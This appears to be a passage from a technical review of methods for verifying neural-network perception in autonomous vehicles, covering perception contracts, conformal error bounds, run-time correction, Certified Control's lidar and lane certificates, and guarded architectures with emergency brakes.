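| Unsafe flights in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The most useful finding was that a low sun could make the network fail in normal ambient light, where Li and colleagues had expected the landing system to work well. At sun angles of roughly 14° to 23°, glare made the runway so bright that the network could not find the key points, and the algorithm removed these conditions. In ambient light about half as strong, the same sun helped by lighting a runway that would otherwise have been too dark. An engineer who varied ambient light and sun angle separately could have missed the dangerous combination.

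The proof supports less than the table may suggest, because it assumes that every reading in a flight is inside the contract. In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings were outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. One landing left the set of states that the researchers had calculated, although it stayed within the required boxes. In the bound from the street example, E is now the event that at least one reading in a flight breaks the contract. Unless the bad readings were concentrated in a few flights, P(E) is close to one and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The main evidence that the system lands safely is then the 30 safe landings, which by the 3/n rule support only a failure rate below about 10%.

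### Correcting readings at run time

A contract starts from the true state, which nobody knows while the vehicle is moving. Engineers can turn it around and ask which true states could have produced a given reading y. This set is the preimage of the contract:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x).

If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is always in this set. For example, suppose that in fog a car's perception overestimates the gap to the car in front by at most 15 m and underestimates it by at most 5 m. A reading of 50 m then means the true gap is between 35 m and 55 m, and a cautious controller acts as if it were 35 m. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance was 43 m, so the rear car would now brake, which it did not do with the uncorrected reading.

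In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tried this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. Standard software located the pad from a printed marker, and a small neural network, trained on 5,000 measurements, converted each reading into an ellipsoid of possible positions. The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fitted into a target box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm; otherwise, it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, but in only one when it treated its readings as exact. The method does not guarantee that a new measurement will be better than the last, so in principle the quadcopter could keep measuring forever.

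In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply the idea to a simulated car that follows another car along a lane. One network detects the car in front, and LaneNet detects the lane. At each step, the correction has three parts:

1. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random instead of fixed, processes the reading many times. Each pass gives a slightly different possible state, and together these form the preimage.
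2. A risk function picks the most dangerous of these states, such as the one with the shortest gap.
3. The ordinary controller acts as if this state were the true one.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays in the safe set if perception conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in the riskier of two states is also safe in the other. The condition on actions is reasonable for the gap to the car in front, because braking hard enough for a 35 m gap is also hard enough for a 55 m gap. It is less reasonable for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, no single turn is right for both positions. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk function by trial and error to satisfy the condition.

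The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks alone, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. In the other 12, the logged true state was at times outside the calculated set, so the theorem did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it had not become safe simply by driving very slowly or stopping.

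These results are encouraging for moderate errors in distance, but missed vehicles are harder to handle. If fog can hide a car 20 m ahead, a conforming contract has to allow the output "no car" in that state. Whenever the network outputs "no car" in fog, there could then be a car at 20 m, so the corrected vehicle has to brake. This is safe, but it means the vehicle effectively can't drive in such fog.

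### From measured errors to a stated probability

The proofs require a bound that holds for a whole journey, and a share of individual readings, such as 91.2%, does not provide one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide such a bound. It uses a set of measured errors to calculate a bound that covers the next error with a stated probability, without knowledge of the network or of how its errors are distributed.

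*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule for bounding perception error. The rule sorts N measured errors, called the calibration errors, from smallest to largest. For a coverage probability of 1 − α, the bound on the error of one new reading is the calibration error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 calibration errors and a coverage probability of 95%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

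The new error and the 99 earlier ones make 100 errors. If nothing distinguishes the new one from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% probability that its rank is 95 or lower and it stays within the bound. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally probable. This is weaker than independence, but it still requires the new reading to come from the same kind of situation as the old ones.

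The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration errors and over conditions. A particular set of 99 errors has about a 1 in 20 chance of giving a bound that covers less than 91% of new readings. If nine readings in ten come from bright light, a bound that holds for all the bright readings but only half of the dark ones still has 95% coverage.

The guarantee weakens quickly as a vehicle takes more readings. Suppose each of 20 steps has an error bound that holds with 95% probability. The union bound limits the chance of at least one failure to the sum of the individual chances, which is 20 × 5% = 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The true chance of no failure can't be determined without more information. It would be about 36% if failures were independent and could be as high as 95% if they always occurred together.

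Guaranteeing 95% over all 20 steps in this way limits each step's failure probability to 5%/20 = 0.25%, so each bound needs 99.75% coverage. That takes at least 399 calibration readings per step, because with fewer the rule gives a position beyond the end of the list. With exactly 399, the position is 400 × 0.9975 = 399, so the bound is the largest error among that step's calibration readings.

Treating each run as a single observation is more efficient. An engineer records 99 complete runs, notes the largest error in each, and takes the 95th smallest of these maxima as the bound. With 95% probability, the error stays within this bound at every step of a new run. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. The method therefore avoids the difficulty with glare on the taxiway.

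Every version of the method needs many calibration runs to rule out rare failures. A bound that fails in at most one run in a million, for example, needs at least 999,999.

### Different bounds for different states

A single error bound for a whole run must cover the network's largest error, so the proof has to allow for errors of that size everywhere. The set of states the vehicle might reach grows with every step and may soon include unsafe ones, even if the vehicle is never in danger. Waite and colleagues reduce this effect with a separate bound for each region of the state space.

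For each of M regions, the method takes the largest error in that region from each calibration run and applies the conformal rule with a failure probability of α/M. By the union bound, all the bounds then hold together with a probability of at least 1 − α. Using more regions lets the bounds follow the network's real accuracy more closely, but each bound then needs higher coverage. With seven regions and α = 5%, each bound needs 99.3% coverage.

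A search algorithm sets the borders between regions to keep the bounds small where the vehicle often goes, especially early in a run, because early errors have the most time to grow. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to calculate the bounds. The guarantee remains valid because the regions do not depend on the data used to calculate the bounds.

The test system was Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second controls the engine using that estimate and the car's true speed. The table shows the widest range of positions the car might occupy at any of 90 steps, with 95% confidence. The track is 1.8 units long.

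| Error bounds | Widest range of positions | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole track | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Three chosen regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven chosen regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With a single bound, the proof shows only that the car is somewhere in a range covering half the track. Seven well-chosen regions make this range one-eighth as wide, which is about half the width given by the best earlier method, bounds that vary by time step. The calculation takes about five times as long, because it must split any set of possible states that crosses a border between regions and follow each part separately. Mountain Car has only two state variables, position and speed, and the network estimated only one of them. An aircraft with six or twelve state variables could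 need many more regions and much more computation.

### New places and new behaviour

The main objection to all these bounds is that they describe only the conditions under which the errors were measured. Li and colleagues concede that their contracts make sense only if states and conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples. Conformal prediction needs the same assumption in the form of exchangeability. In the example with 95% coverage, the bound held for half of the dark readings, so moving the vehicle to a night shift would reduce coverage to 50%, even with the same network and calculation.

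Sun and colleagues measured how quickly this can happen. They collected their training data with the shortest delay the camera software allowed, and the true position was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. As they let the camera image lag further behind the drone's other sensor, the figure rose step by step to 11.05%. Each test had only about 300 measurements, so the smallest figures are rough, but the trend is clear. One number in the software settings controls the delay, and an engineer might change it without thinking of the safety case.

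Recalibrating on new data can make an error bound valid again after conditions change. Waite and colleagues trained their position network on sharp images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in both the calibration and the test runs. The network became much less accurate in some places, but the bounds accounted for the blur because the calibration runs contained it too. Conformal prediction therefore remains valid when the data shift between training and calibration, but not when they shift between calibration and use.

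The vehicle's own controller can also cause distribution shift, because it determines where the vehicle goes and therefore what the camera sees next. Suppose engineers calibrate a lane-keeping network with a controller that stays near the centre of the lane, and then install one that cuts across the inside of bends. The new controller takes the car to the edges of the lane, where the network may be less accurate, and the larger errors may take the car further out still. The calibration runs no longer represent the car's behaviour, even though the road and the weather are the same.

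Waite and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the same controller produces both the calibration runs and later runs. This is awkward in practice because an engineer who finds large errors in some region will want to change the controller, and the new controller needs new calibration runs. The researchers leave for future work the use of data from a different controller and the step from simulation to a real vehicle.

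Researchers measure conformance to a contract only as a share of samples, and this share depends on how they choose the samples. If the contract held for every state in the region, it would not matter how often the vehicle visited each one. In both of Li and colleagues' tests, the simulated flights happened to be easier than the samples, but another controller could make the flights harder. The drone's particle filter uses earlier images as well as the current one, so its error at a given point also depends on the path the drone took to get there.

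Run-time correction is meant to change how the vehicle behaves. Miao and colleagues collected their data with a safe controller, then let the corrected system drive with three controllers. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, and another controller had none on the same tracks in the same weather. It seems likely that some controllers brought the car into situations that the training data covered poorly, since according to the logs, all 12 failures happened because the true state was outside the calculated set. The controllers may instead differ only in how well they tolerate errors.

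### Checking the model at the deployment site

An operator who moves a vehicle to a new place could measure everything again and repeat the proof. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose to keep the old proof and check whether its assumptions about perception fit the new site. Their framework has three steps:

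1. At the original site, measure an interval for each error rate in each cell, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for the braking car.
2. Have a model checker find the lowest probability of safe operation that any values within these intervals allow. Call this 1 − β.
3. At the new site, record runs in which the true states are known. From these, calculate the probability that the new site's error rates lie within the old intervals. Call this 1 − γ.

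The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system at the new site meets the safety requirement with a probability of at least 1 − β. More data from the new site can raise the confidence, but it does not change the bound 1 − β, which comes from the old proof.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Before seeing any data from the new site, Peper and colleagues treat all error rates as equally plausible. Each reading then raises the probability of the rates that agree with it. Suppose the old interval for the error rate in one cell is 3% to 8%. With no new readings, the probability that the new site's rate lies in this interval is 5%, the width of the interval. After 100 readings with 5 errors, it is about 74%, and after 1,000 readings with 50 errors, it is above 99%. If instead 20 of 100 readings are wrong, the probability is practically zero, and the operator knows that the old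 proof does not apply.

The check therefore detects a site where the network's error rates are clearly different, if there are enough readings with known true states. Peper and colleagues report that it reliably separated familiar from altered conditions in an artificial navigation task and in Mountain Car. It also responds to harmless differences. A site with an error rate of 1% fails the check because that rate is outside the interval from 3% to 8%, even though the network works better there. A low result can also mean too little data, as when ten readings without an error give a probability of only about 32%.

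The cautious way to combine the cells into one figure is to take the lowest probability in any cell, and the theorem behind the guarantee applies to this version. But a vehicle visits some cells so rarely that they have few readings, which makes the lowest figure nearly always low. Peper and colleagues therefore use the median in practice. A median can be high even when almost half of the cells do not fit at all, and on a taxiway the cells with little data would include those at the edge, where an error matters most. Even the lowest figure may be too high, because the old proof holds only if all cells fit at once. If each of 100 cells fits with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the probability that all of them fit is 37%.

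The check misses some changes. It counts only how often each estimate occurs in each cell, so a site with the same error rates but more persistent glare would pass. It treats the equations of motion as known, so it does not detect worn brakes or a slippery surface. It is also done before deployment, so a good result from data collected during a dry week in June does not cover the low sun of December, and somebody has to decide when to measure again. Each new measurement needs true states from a more accurate source, such as the motion-capture cameras in Sun and colleagues' laboratory, and few airports or streets have one.

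## A model car that must show its evidence: taking perception out of the trusted base

The methods so far all need a figure for how often, or by how much, the network errs. Jackson and colleagues designed an architecture, Certified Control, that is meant to work without one. The main system, neural or not, proposes an action and must supply evidence that the action is safe. A small program, the monitor, checks the evidence and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. In the simplest case, the car then stops.

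The main system sends its evidence in a certificate, which contains the proposed action, some sensor readings and, where needed, an interpretation of them, such as "no obstacle within 30 m". The sensor signs each reading digitally, so the main system can choose which readings to send but cannot change them or make them up.

Unlike the proof that the sceptical argument started from, the monitor's proof relies only on the signed readings, not on the network's state estimate. The network is therefore outside the trusted base, which consists of the monitor, the sensors, the low-level controls and the actuators. If the network misjudges the scene, the main system should be unable to assemble valid evidence, so the car stops needlessly instead of crashing.

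### Finding and checking

The design depends on answers often being much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes about two dozen trial divisions, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Researchers who verify neural networks also separate finding from checking. Their verification programs are large and may contain bugs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a verifier such as Marabou can therefore output a proof with its result, so that only a much simpler proof checker has to be correct.

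Some answers are hard to check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have the same structure. A "yes" is easy to check if it comes with a list that matches each point in one graph to a point in the other. A "no" seems to require going through every possible matching, although probabilistic checks can give high confidence in some cases. For perception, the question is which claims about a street can come with evidence that is easy to check.

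### Three demands on a monitor

An ordinary monitor interprets the sensor data itself. Jackson and colleagues considered building one with a simplified perception system and gave up the idea, because they concluded that it could not meet three demands at once:

- It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
- It should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk.
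- It should be sensitive, meaning that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions and does not merely soften a crash.

Automatic emergency brakes are not sensitive, because they may act too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

The main example is snow, which reflects lidar pulses. A simple monitor that intervenes when more than 10% of the pulses come back from within the stopping distance would miss a motorcycle that blocks 8% of them. With a much lower limit, snow would stop the car on an empty road. A monitor that could distinguish snowflakes from obstacles would avoid both errors, but the software needed to filter out snow would probably make it too complex to verify.

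This example does not prove the general claim. An ordinary monitor could delete every lidar point nearer than the stopping distance, snowflake or not, and check whether the remaining points are close enough together to rule out an obstacle. Deleting scattered snowflakes would leave small holes, while deleting a motorcycle would leave a large one. Jackson and colleagues' own monitor applies essentially this test, which needs no snow filter or certificate. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a trade-off. It reports that a verifiable monitor with its own lidar detector braked too readily because it could not determine which lane an obstacle was in. Certificates should therefore help most where finding the answer is hard, as it is with lanes.

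### The lidar certificate

A lidar point is good evidence because a pulse that reflects from a surface 40 m away must have travelled that distance without hitting anything solid. If enough such pulses pass through the lane ahead, there is no room between them for a large obstacle.

The main system first removes the points that it takes for snowflakes, which have unusually few neighbours. It arranges the rest in horizontal rows and sends them to the monitor with a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane at the stopping distance. Since the reflections come from different distances, the monitor projects each point onto the plane of this rectangle. For a stopping distance of 30 m, a point 60 m ahead and 2 m to the right becomes a point 1 m to the right. The monitor then makes three checks:

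1. Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance ahead.
2. Spread: each row reaches from the left edge of the rectangle to the right edge, and the rows reach from top to bottom.
3. Density: neighbouring points in a row are no further apart than a set limit, neighbouring rows are no further apart than another limit, and no point strays too far from the height of its row.

Suppose the points in one row are at most 20 cm apart and reach both edges of the lane. Any stretch of the row longer than 20 cm must then contain at least one point. An obstacle wider than 20 cm and nearer than 30 m would have reflected the pulse for that point, and the point would have failed the distance check. The same reasoning applies vertically, so no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be nearer than the stopping distance. Obstacles closer to the car block a wider angle, so they are easier to detect.

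The main system can still leave out points, by mistake or on purpose. If it leaves out the points on a motorcycle, the rows will have a gap and fail the density check.

### Confetti, cables and 32 lines of code

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model race car with a real lidar unit. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then altered the main system so that it wrongly removed the lidar points on plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificate because of the resulting gaps. They do not report the number of runs, so the tests show that the design can work but not how often it fails.

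The monitor has 32 lines of code and the software that produces the certificate has 2,162. Of these, 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries and 98 are specific to the certificate. The library code belongs in the comparison because a bug in it would matter if it were in the trusted base. An early version of the monitor sorted the points itself. Jackson and colleagues moved that task to the main system, which took Python's sorting function out of the trusted base.

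A hand proof shows that the code carries out the published checks, by stating what is true before and after each pass through each loop. The Z3 solver confirmed the one-row argument for up to about 100 points, and a short written proof covers any number. The step from one row to a whole obstacle has only a brief written argument, which contains an error. Suppose rows may be up to 30 cm apart and points may stray up to 5 cm from their row. According to the stated theorem, the certificate excludes any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than 35 cm. The correct limit is 40 cm, because a point in the upper row can be 5 cm too high while one in the lower row is 5 cm too low, so an obstacle 38 cm tall could fit between them.

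More seriously, the published checks do not require a row of points for every row height listed in the certificate. A certificate that lists two heights, at the top and bottom of the lane, and contains no lidar points would pass. The proof that the code matches the specification still holds, because the specification has the same gap. One more line of code would close it. The case supports Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about unvalidated premises, but it also supports using small monitors, because a reader can find such a fault in a one-page specification.

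### What the monitor still has to trust

The lidar tests did not include signatures, but Jackson and colleagues measured how long signing would take. Signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between the sensor and the monitor, but about half a second with RSA, a common public-key method. The certificate's parameters also include the stopping distance, the lane rectangle and the permitted gaps. A real monitor would have to get these from a trusted source, because otherwise a faulty main system could pass any check by supplying generous limits. The stopping distance depends on speed, which the model car could not measure accurately enough, so the monitor always assumed top speed.

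A signature shows that a reading came from the sensor, but not that it is true. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that lidar units are computers and not simply trusted measuring devices, since an attacker who gets code into one can make it report a false scene that looks valid. Open roads present a more ordinary difficulty, because a pulse that hits nothing within range returns no reflection and so gives the certificate no point to use. A designer could count missing reflections as empty space, but only by assuming that within a known range a missing reflection always means there is no solid surface. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) makes this assumption for an air taxi.

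Some obstacles can also fit through the gaps. The theorem rules out only those that are both wide and tall enough, so a thin upright pole or a slanting bar can go undetected. Low objects lying across the lane are a particular problem because the lidar's rows are at fixed angles. If the rows are 2° apart, they are about a metre apart at a distance of 30 m, so a person lying on the road might fit between them. The main system cannot make the rows denser, so the monitor must either allow one-metre gaps or limit the car to speeds at which it doesn't need to see 30 m ahead.

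The monitor cannot distinguish between obstacles of the same size. A paper bag and a falling rock leave the same hole, so the car has to stop for both. Jackson and colleagues reply that this is a weakness of the lidar certificate, not of the architecture. The justification for a sound method of recognising harmless objects could presumably become part of a certificate, and if nobody can justify a method from concrete evidence, that is a reason to doubt it. They add that such limits make the safety property weaker but not less credible.

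The reply is convincing about credibility, but it understates what the car loses. A network may recognise paper bags correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 even though nobody can explain why, and the monitor has to ignore that ability. Jackson and colleagues say their most fundamental assumption is that a logical safety case must be able to justify the main system's design, and a single network from camera to steering wheel does not satisfy it.

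Tolerance now depends on unverified software as well. If a bug stops the main system from producing a good certificate, the monitor intervenes even when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable, because critical systems often shut down when an internal check fails, but they concede that it is a problem where stopping is risky, as on a motorway. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) divided the work in the same way for simulated robots that had to stop within 5 cm of a target in a tight space, and their results give an idea of how often a certificate may be missing. The best existing planner they adapted found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 of these led to a certificate. Their own planner, which takes the certificate into account as it searches, led to 61 certificates. Even with a certificate, their proof assumes that the robot's map covers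 all occupied space, so perception remains in the trusted base.

### Lane lines and railway signs

The lidar certificate shows that a rectangle is empty, but the main system has to place the rectangle in the right lane. Jackson and colleagues designed another certificate for this. The main system sends a signed camera image and two curves, which are its estimates of the lane lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, about 3.7 m on an American motorway. It then uses simple image processing to check that the image has bright, sharp-edged marks along the curves.

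They tested it on recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several wrong lanes but also rejected correct ones when other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Jackson and colleagues argue that the certificate only exposes this weakness, since any system that infers a lane from faint paint is risky, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings.

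A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and similar reflections appear to have led Tesla cars to steer towards barriers. Jackson and colleagues therefore added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with the model car, the monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But the main system also calculates where the ground is, and the monitor cannot check that calculation, so it is back in the trusted base. The researchers verified neither version of the lane monitor.

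They consider lane certificates inherently less trustworthy than lidar certificates, because a lane line is a social convention. A lidar reflection from 40 m away is physical evidence that the space in between is empty, whereas white paint is evidence of a lane only if the people who painted it intended to mark one. Old markings at roadworks can pass both checks.

Railway signs are also conventions, but with a strictly prescribed appearance. In Germany, three signs for shunting trains each show two half-discs and differ only in their angle. One means stop and the other two allow the train to pass. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, had a neural network find the signs, and a monitor then looked for two shapes of similar size at the expected angle. They tested three sizes of network on generated images containing 43,638 signs:

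| Network | Correct detections, without monitor | Correct detections, with monitor | False detections, without monitor | False detections, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25,514 | 21,714 | 4,597 | 2 |
| Small | 26,790 | 22,831 | 3,545 | 3 |
| Medium | 22,728 | 20,460 | 5,944 | 0 |

The monitor removed nearly all false detections and 10–15% of the correct ones. The task was somewhat artificial, since Roßbach and Leuschel made the images by pasting distorted copies of a few sign pictures onto railway scenes. They have not yet verified the monitor.

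With the monitor, the system finds only about half of the signs. If a train may move only after detecting a sign that allows it, missing that sign just makes the train wait. But if the network misses a stop sign, it produces no certificate, and the monitor has nothing to check. Certificates therefore protect against missed signs only if the train must stay stopped until it has evidence that it may move.

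The idea has also spread to software agents that act on what they see on a screen. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) proposes letting such an agent act only if certificates support the claims behind the action, for instance that a text-recognition program read "Pay Vendor A" with a confidence of 0.93. These certificates make a claim traceable to its source "without claiming perceptual truth", so somebody still has to trust the text recognition.

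### Checking where an object is

Many robots need the exact position and orientation, or pose, of a known object. A neural network can estimate the pose from an image or a lidar scan, and the estimate is comparatively easy to check if engineers have a digital model of the object. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) places this digital model at the estimated pose and compares it with the measured points and the outline in the image. If both match, the estimate is "observably correct".

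An observably correct pose can still be wrong. If a mug's handle is hidden, for example, the model fits the visible part equally well at many angles. *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) therefore also requires a certificate of non-degeneracy, which shows that only one pose fits the data. An estimate with both certificates is provably within a stated distance of the truth. This guarantees a network's output without a specification in terms of pixels, which the sceptic said was missing. The guarantee applies to one output at a time and only to objects whose shape is known.

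In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) use a single image, and no learned network, to calculate a set of camera poses that must contain the true one. They divide all possible poses into small boxes. For each box, they calculate in advance every pixel that the target, such as a runway marking, could cover. When an image arrives, the program discards the boxes that could not have produced it and uses the target's corners to narrow down the rest. A system could then accept a network's estimate only if it lies within the remaining set.

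For all 138 real images of a road sign, the set contained the true pose. After basic noise removal, it covered an average of 1.2% of the range of poses considered, and the calculation took about two seconds. An aircraft landing at 70 m/s travels 140 m in that time, though faster software would reduce the delay. The guarantee holds only if noise changes no more than a set number of pixels, which Ladner and colleagues determined empirically, and doesn't erase the target's edges. The program must also have identified the target correctly. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) begins with the case in which the target is fully visible and alone in the picture, which avoids the problem of identifying it.

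### People who may move

A lidar certificate shows only that the path is free at one moment, but the path must stay free until the car has passed or stopped. Parked cars and fallen branches stay where they are, but a pedestrian may move into the path during that time.

The geometry of the certificate makes this worse. The pulses spread out from a single point, so if they cover a lane 3.6 m wide at 30 m, they cover only 1.2 m of it at 10 m, which is less than the width of a car. A stationary object at the side of the lane would have been in view when the car was further back, but a person who steps off the kerb 10 m ahead can be in the car's way without blocking any pulse in the certificate.

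The woman in Tempe was outside the car's lane until about a second and a half before the impact. A certificate for that lane alone would probably have remained valid until then, when the car was already too close to stop. Unlike Uber's software, though, it would not have been affected by the switching between "vehicle" and "other", because its checks do not use labels.

A stricter certificate could cover everywhere a person could come from. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs almost two seconds to stop, and somebody running at 3 m/s covers between five and six metres in that time. The lane and more than five metres on each side would have to be empty. That is often possible on a country road, but in a town the monitor would refuse whenever anyone was on the pavement.

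Human drivers pass pedestrians when they judge that the pedestrians will wait. Sensor readings cannot establish that, because it depends on what the person does next. Signed readings from two successive moments could show a person's position and speed, if the main system can also show that both sets of points belong to the same person. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules like those of RSS to the certificates, for instance for crossing traffic at junctions. The monitor could then check that the car is following the rules, but its guarantee would depend on everyone else following them too. Engineers can find out how often people step out in front of a car only by measuring it, and the rate will be different outside a school than on a motorway.

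## A geofenced drone and an emergency brake: guards with simple sensors

The monitor in Certified Control can only check evidence that the main system sends. Many other designs give the guard its own sensors, so it can intervene even when the main system has missed a hazard completely. The value of such a guard depends on how it interprets its sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby classify guarded systems on that basis in the 2025 edition of their report for ANSR, a programme on assured neurosymbolic systems at the US defence research agency DARPA.

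A guard needs a state estimate and a model of how things move, for instance how far a car travels while braking. Engineers can write the model of movement by hand and check it, which is harder to do for the state estimate. If the guard uses no machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby call the system "assuredly guarded", because engineers can verify the whole guard by conventional methods. They call it "unassuredly guarded" if the guard depends on a learned network, usually for perception.

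### A fence in the air

One example of an assured guard is on a drone flown by neural networks. The drone counts as safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, or geofence. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the networks.

The guard has to act while the drone still has room to stop before the boundary. At 20 m/s, a drone that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. If the navigation system can be wrong by up to 5 m, the guard must act when the measured distance falls to 55 m. The proof is essentially the one for the stop sign, with the boundary in place of the sign. But engineers enter the geofence's coordinates before the flight, so the drone doesn't have to find the boundary in an image, as a car has to find a stop sign. The theorem would hold even if the networks misidentified every object around the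 drone, because it depends only on the navigation system, the flight controls and an assumption about the wind.

The guarantee covers only the boundary. Inside the geofence the drone can still hit a person or a crane, so somebody has to keep people out or show in some other way that the flight does not endanger them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering this when deciding what job a system should do. A self-driving shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with other traffic, but not if it runs on its own closed track.

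On a public road, the guard needs the positions of other road users, which no engineer can enter before the journey.

### Eight ways to arrange the parts

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss eight architectures. In the table, an action guard is a conventional program that checks the planner's proposals against a learned state estimate. A backup guard is a conventional system that uses no learned perception.

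| | Architecture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned perception and learned actions, no guard | Not assured |
| 2 | The same, with a backup guard | Assured |
| 3 | Action guard that uses the planner's state estimate, no backup | Not assurable |
| 4 | Action guard and backup guard | Assured |
| 5 | Action guard with a learned perception system and state estimate of its own, no backup | Not assurable |
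| 6 | Different learned perception systems that contribute to one state estimate, with an action guard | Weakly assured |
| 7 | The same, with a backup guard | Assured |
| 8 | The same, with several backup guards for different conditions | Assured |

Without a guard, any claim about the system depends on the neural networks. A backup guard is enough to make the system assurable, and the geofenced drone needs nothing more. For a car, Bloomfield and Rushby want a careful justification of which hazards the backup covers and whether its interventions are acceptable, because a program without machine learning can perceive a street only crudely.

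An action guard by itself does not make the system assurable, even if engineers verify every line of it, because it inherits the errors in the state estimate. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a guard of this kind when it runs on the car's ordinary perception. It is still worth combining with a backup, because it can often correct a bad plan early and gently, so the backup intervenes less often. Nuclear power stations have a similar hierarchy. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits while it operates, and a third shuts it down. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, so the operator benefits from the second system, which makes shutdowns rare.

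The different verdicts on the fifth and sixth architectures are debatable. Bloomfield and Rushby give separate state estimates no credit because nothing compares them, but they consider a combined estimate weakly assured because different systems contribute to it. The same argument from diversity applies to separate estimates, since the car drives into an undetected pedestrian only if both perception systems miss her. In practice, a combined estimate is better in one respect, because the action guard no longer rejects plans just because its estimate differs from the planner's. But combining estimates can also introduce errors, as the changing labels at Tempe showed. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to combine the systems through a model that predicts the sensor data and corrects itself when a prediction fails.

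They find the eighth architecture the most attractive, followed by the seventh and then the fourth. In all three, the safety claim depends on a backup guard. The learned parts only have to keep the guard from intervening more often than people will tolerate.

### Emergency braking as the backup

The obvious backup for a car is an automatic emergency brake. Many cars with human drivers already have one, and a US rule, as it stood in 2025, requires one on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Some of these brakes also use learned perception, so those don't count as assured guards.

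Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, describe a brake that could count as one. It uses an existing program called Depth Clustering, which finds obstacles by grouping lidar points according to geometric rules. They analysed these rules and showed that, under stated conditions, the program always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar. From this they derive a safe top speed. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle 50 cm high from 40 m away. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 78 km/h. For an obstacle 30 cm high, the distance shrinks to 20 m and the top speed to about 52 km/h. A regulator could therefore choose the lowest object that cars must detect and read off the speed limit that follows from it.

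The brake does not classify obstacles. Bansal and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because a car avoids collisions if it stays out of the total area that obstacles occupy, which is the same however they are classified. They accept that classification helps predict movement. Without it, the guard has to allow for everywhere an obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop.

They chose to detect only whether an obstacle exists after looking at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the automation had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. The fourth was the Tempe crash. They tested the detector on recorded sensor data and the whole system in simulation, where they made the main perception system miss obstacles.

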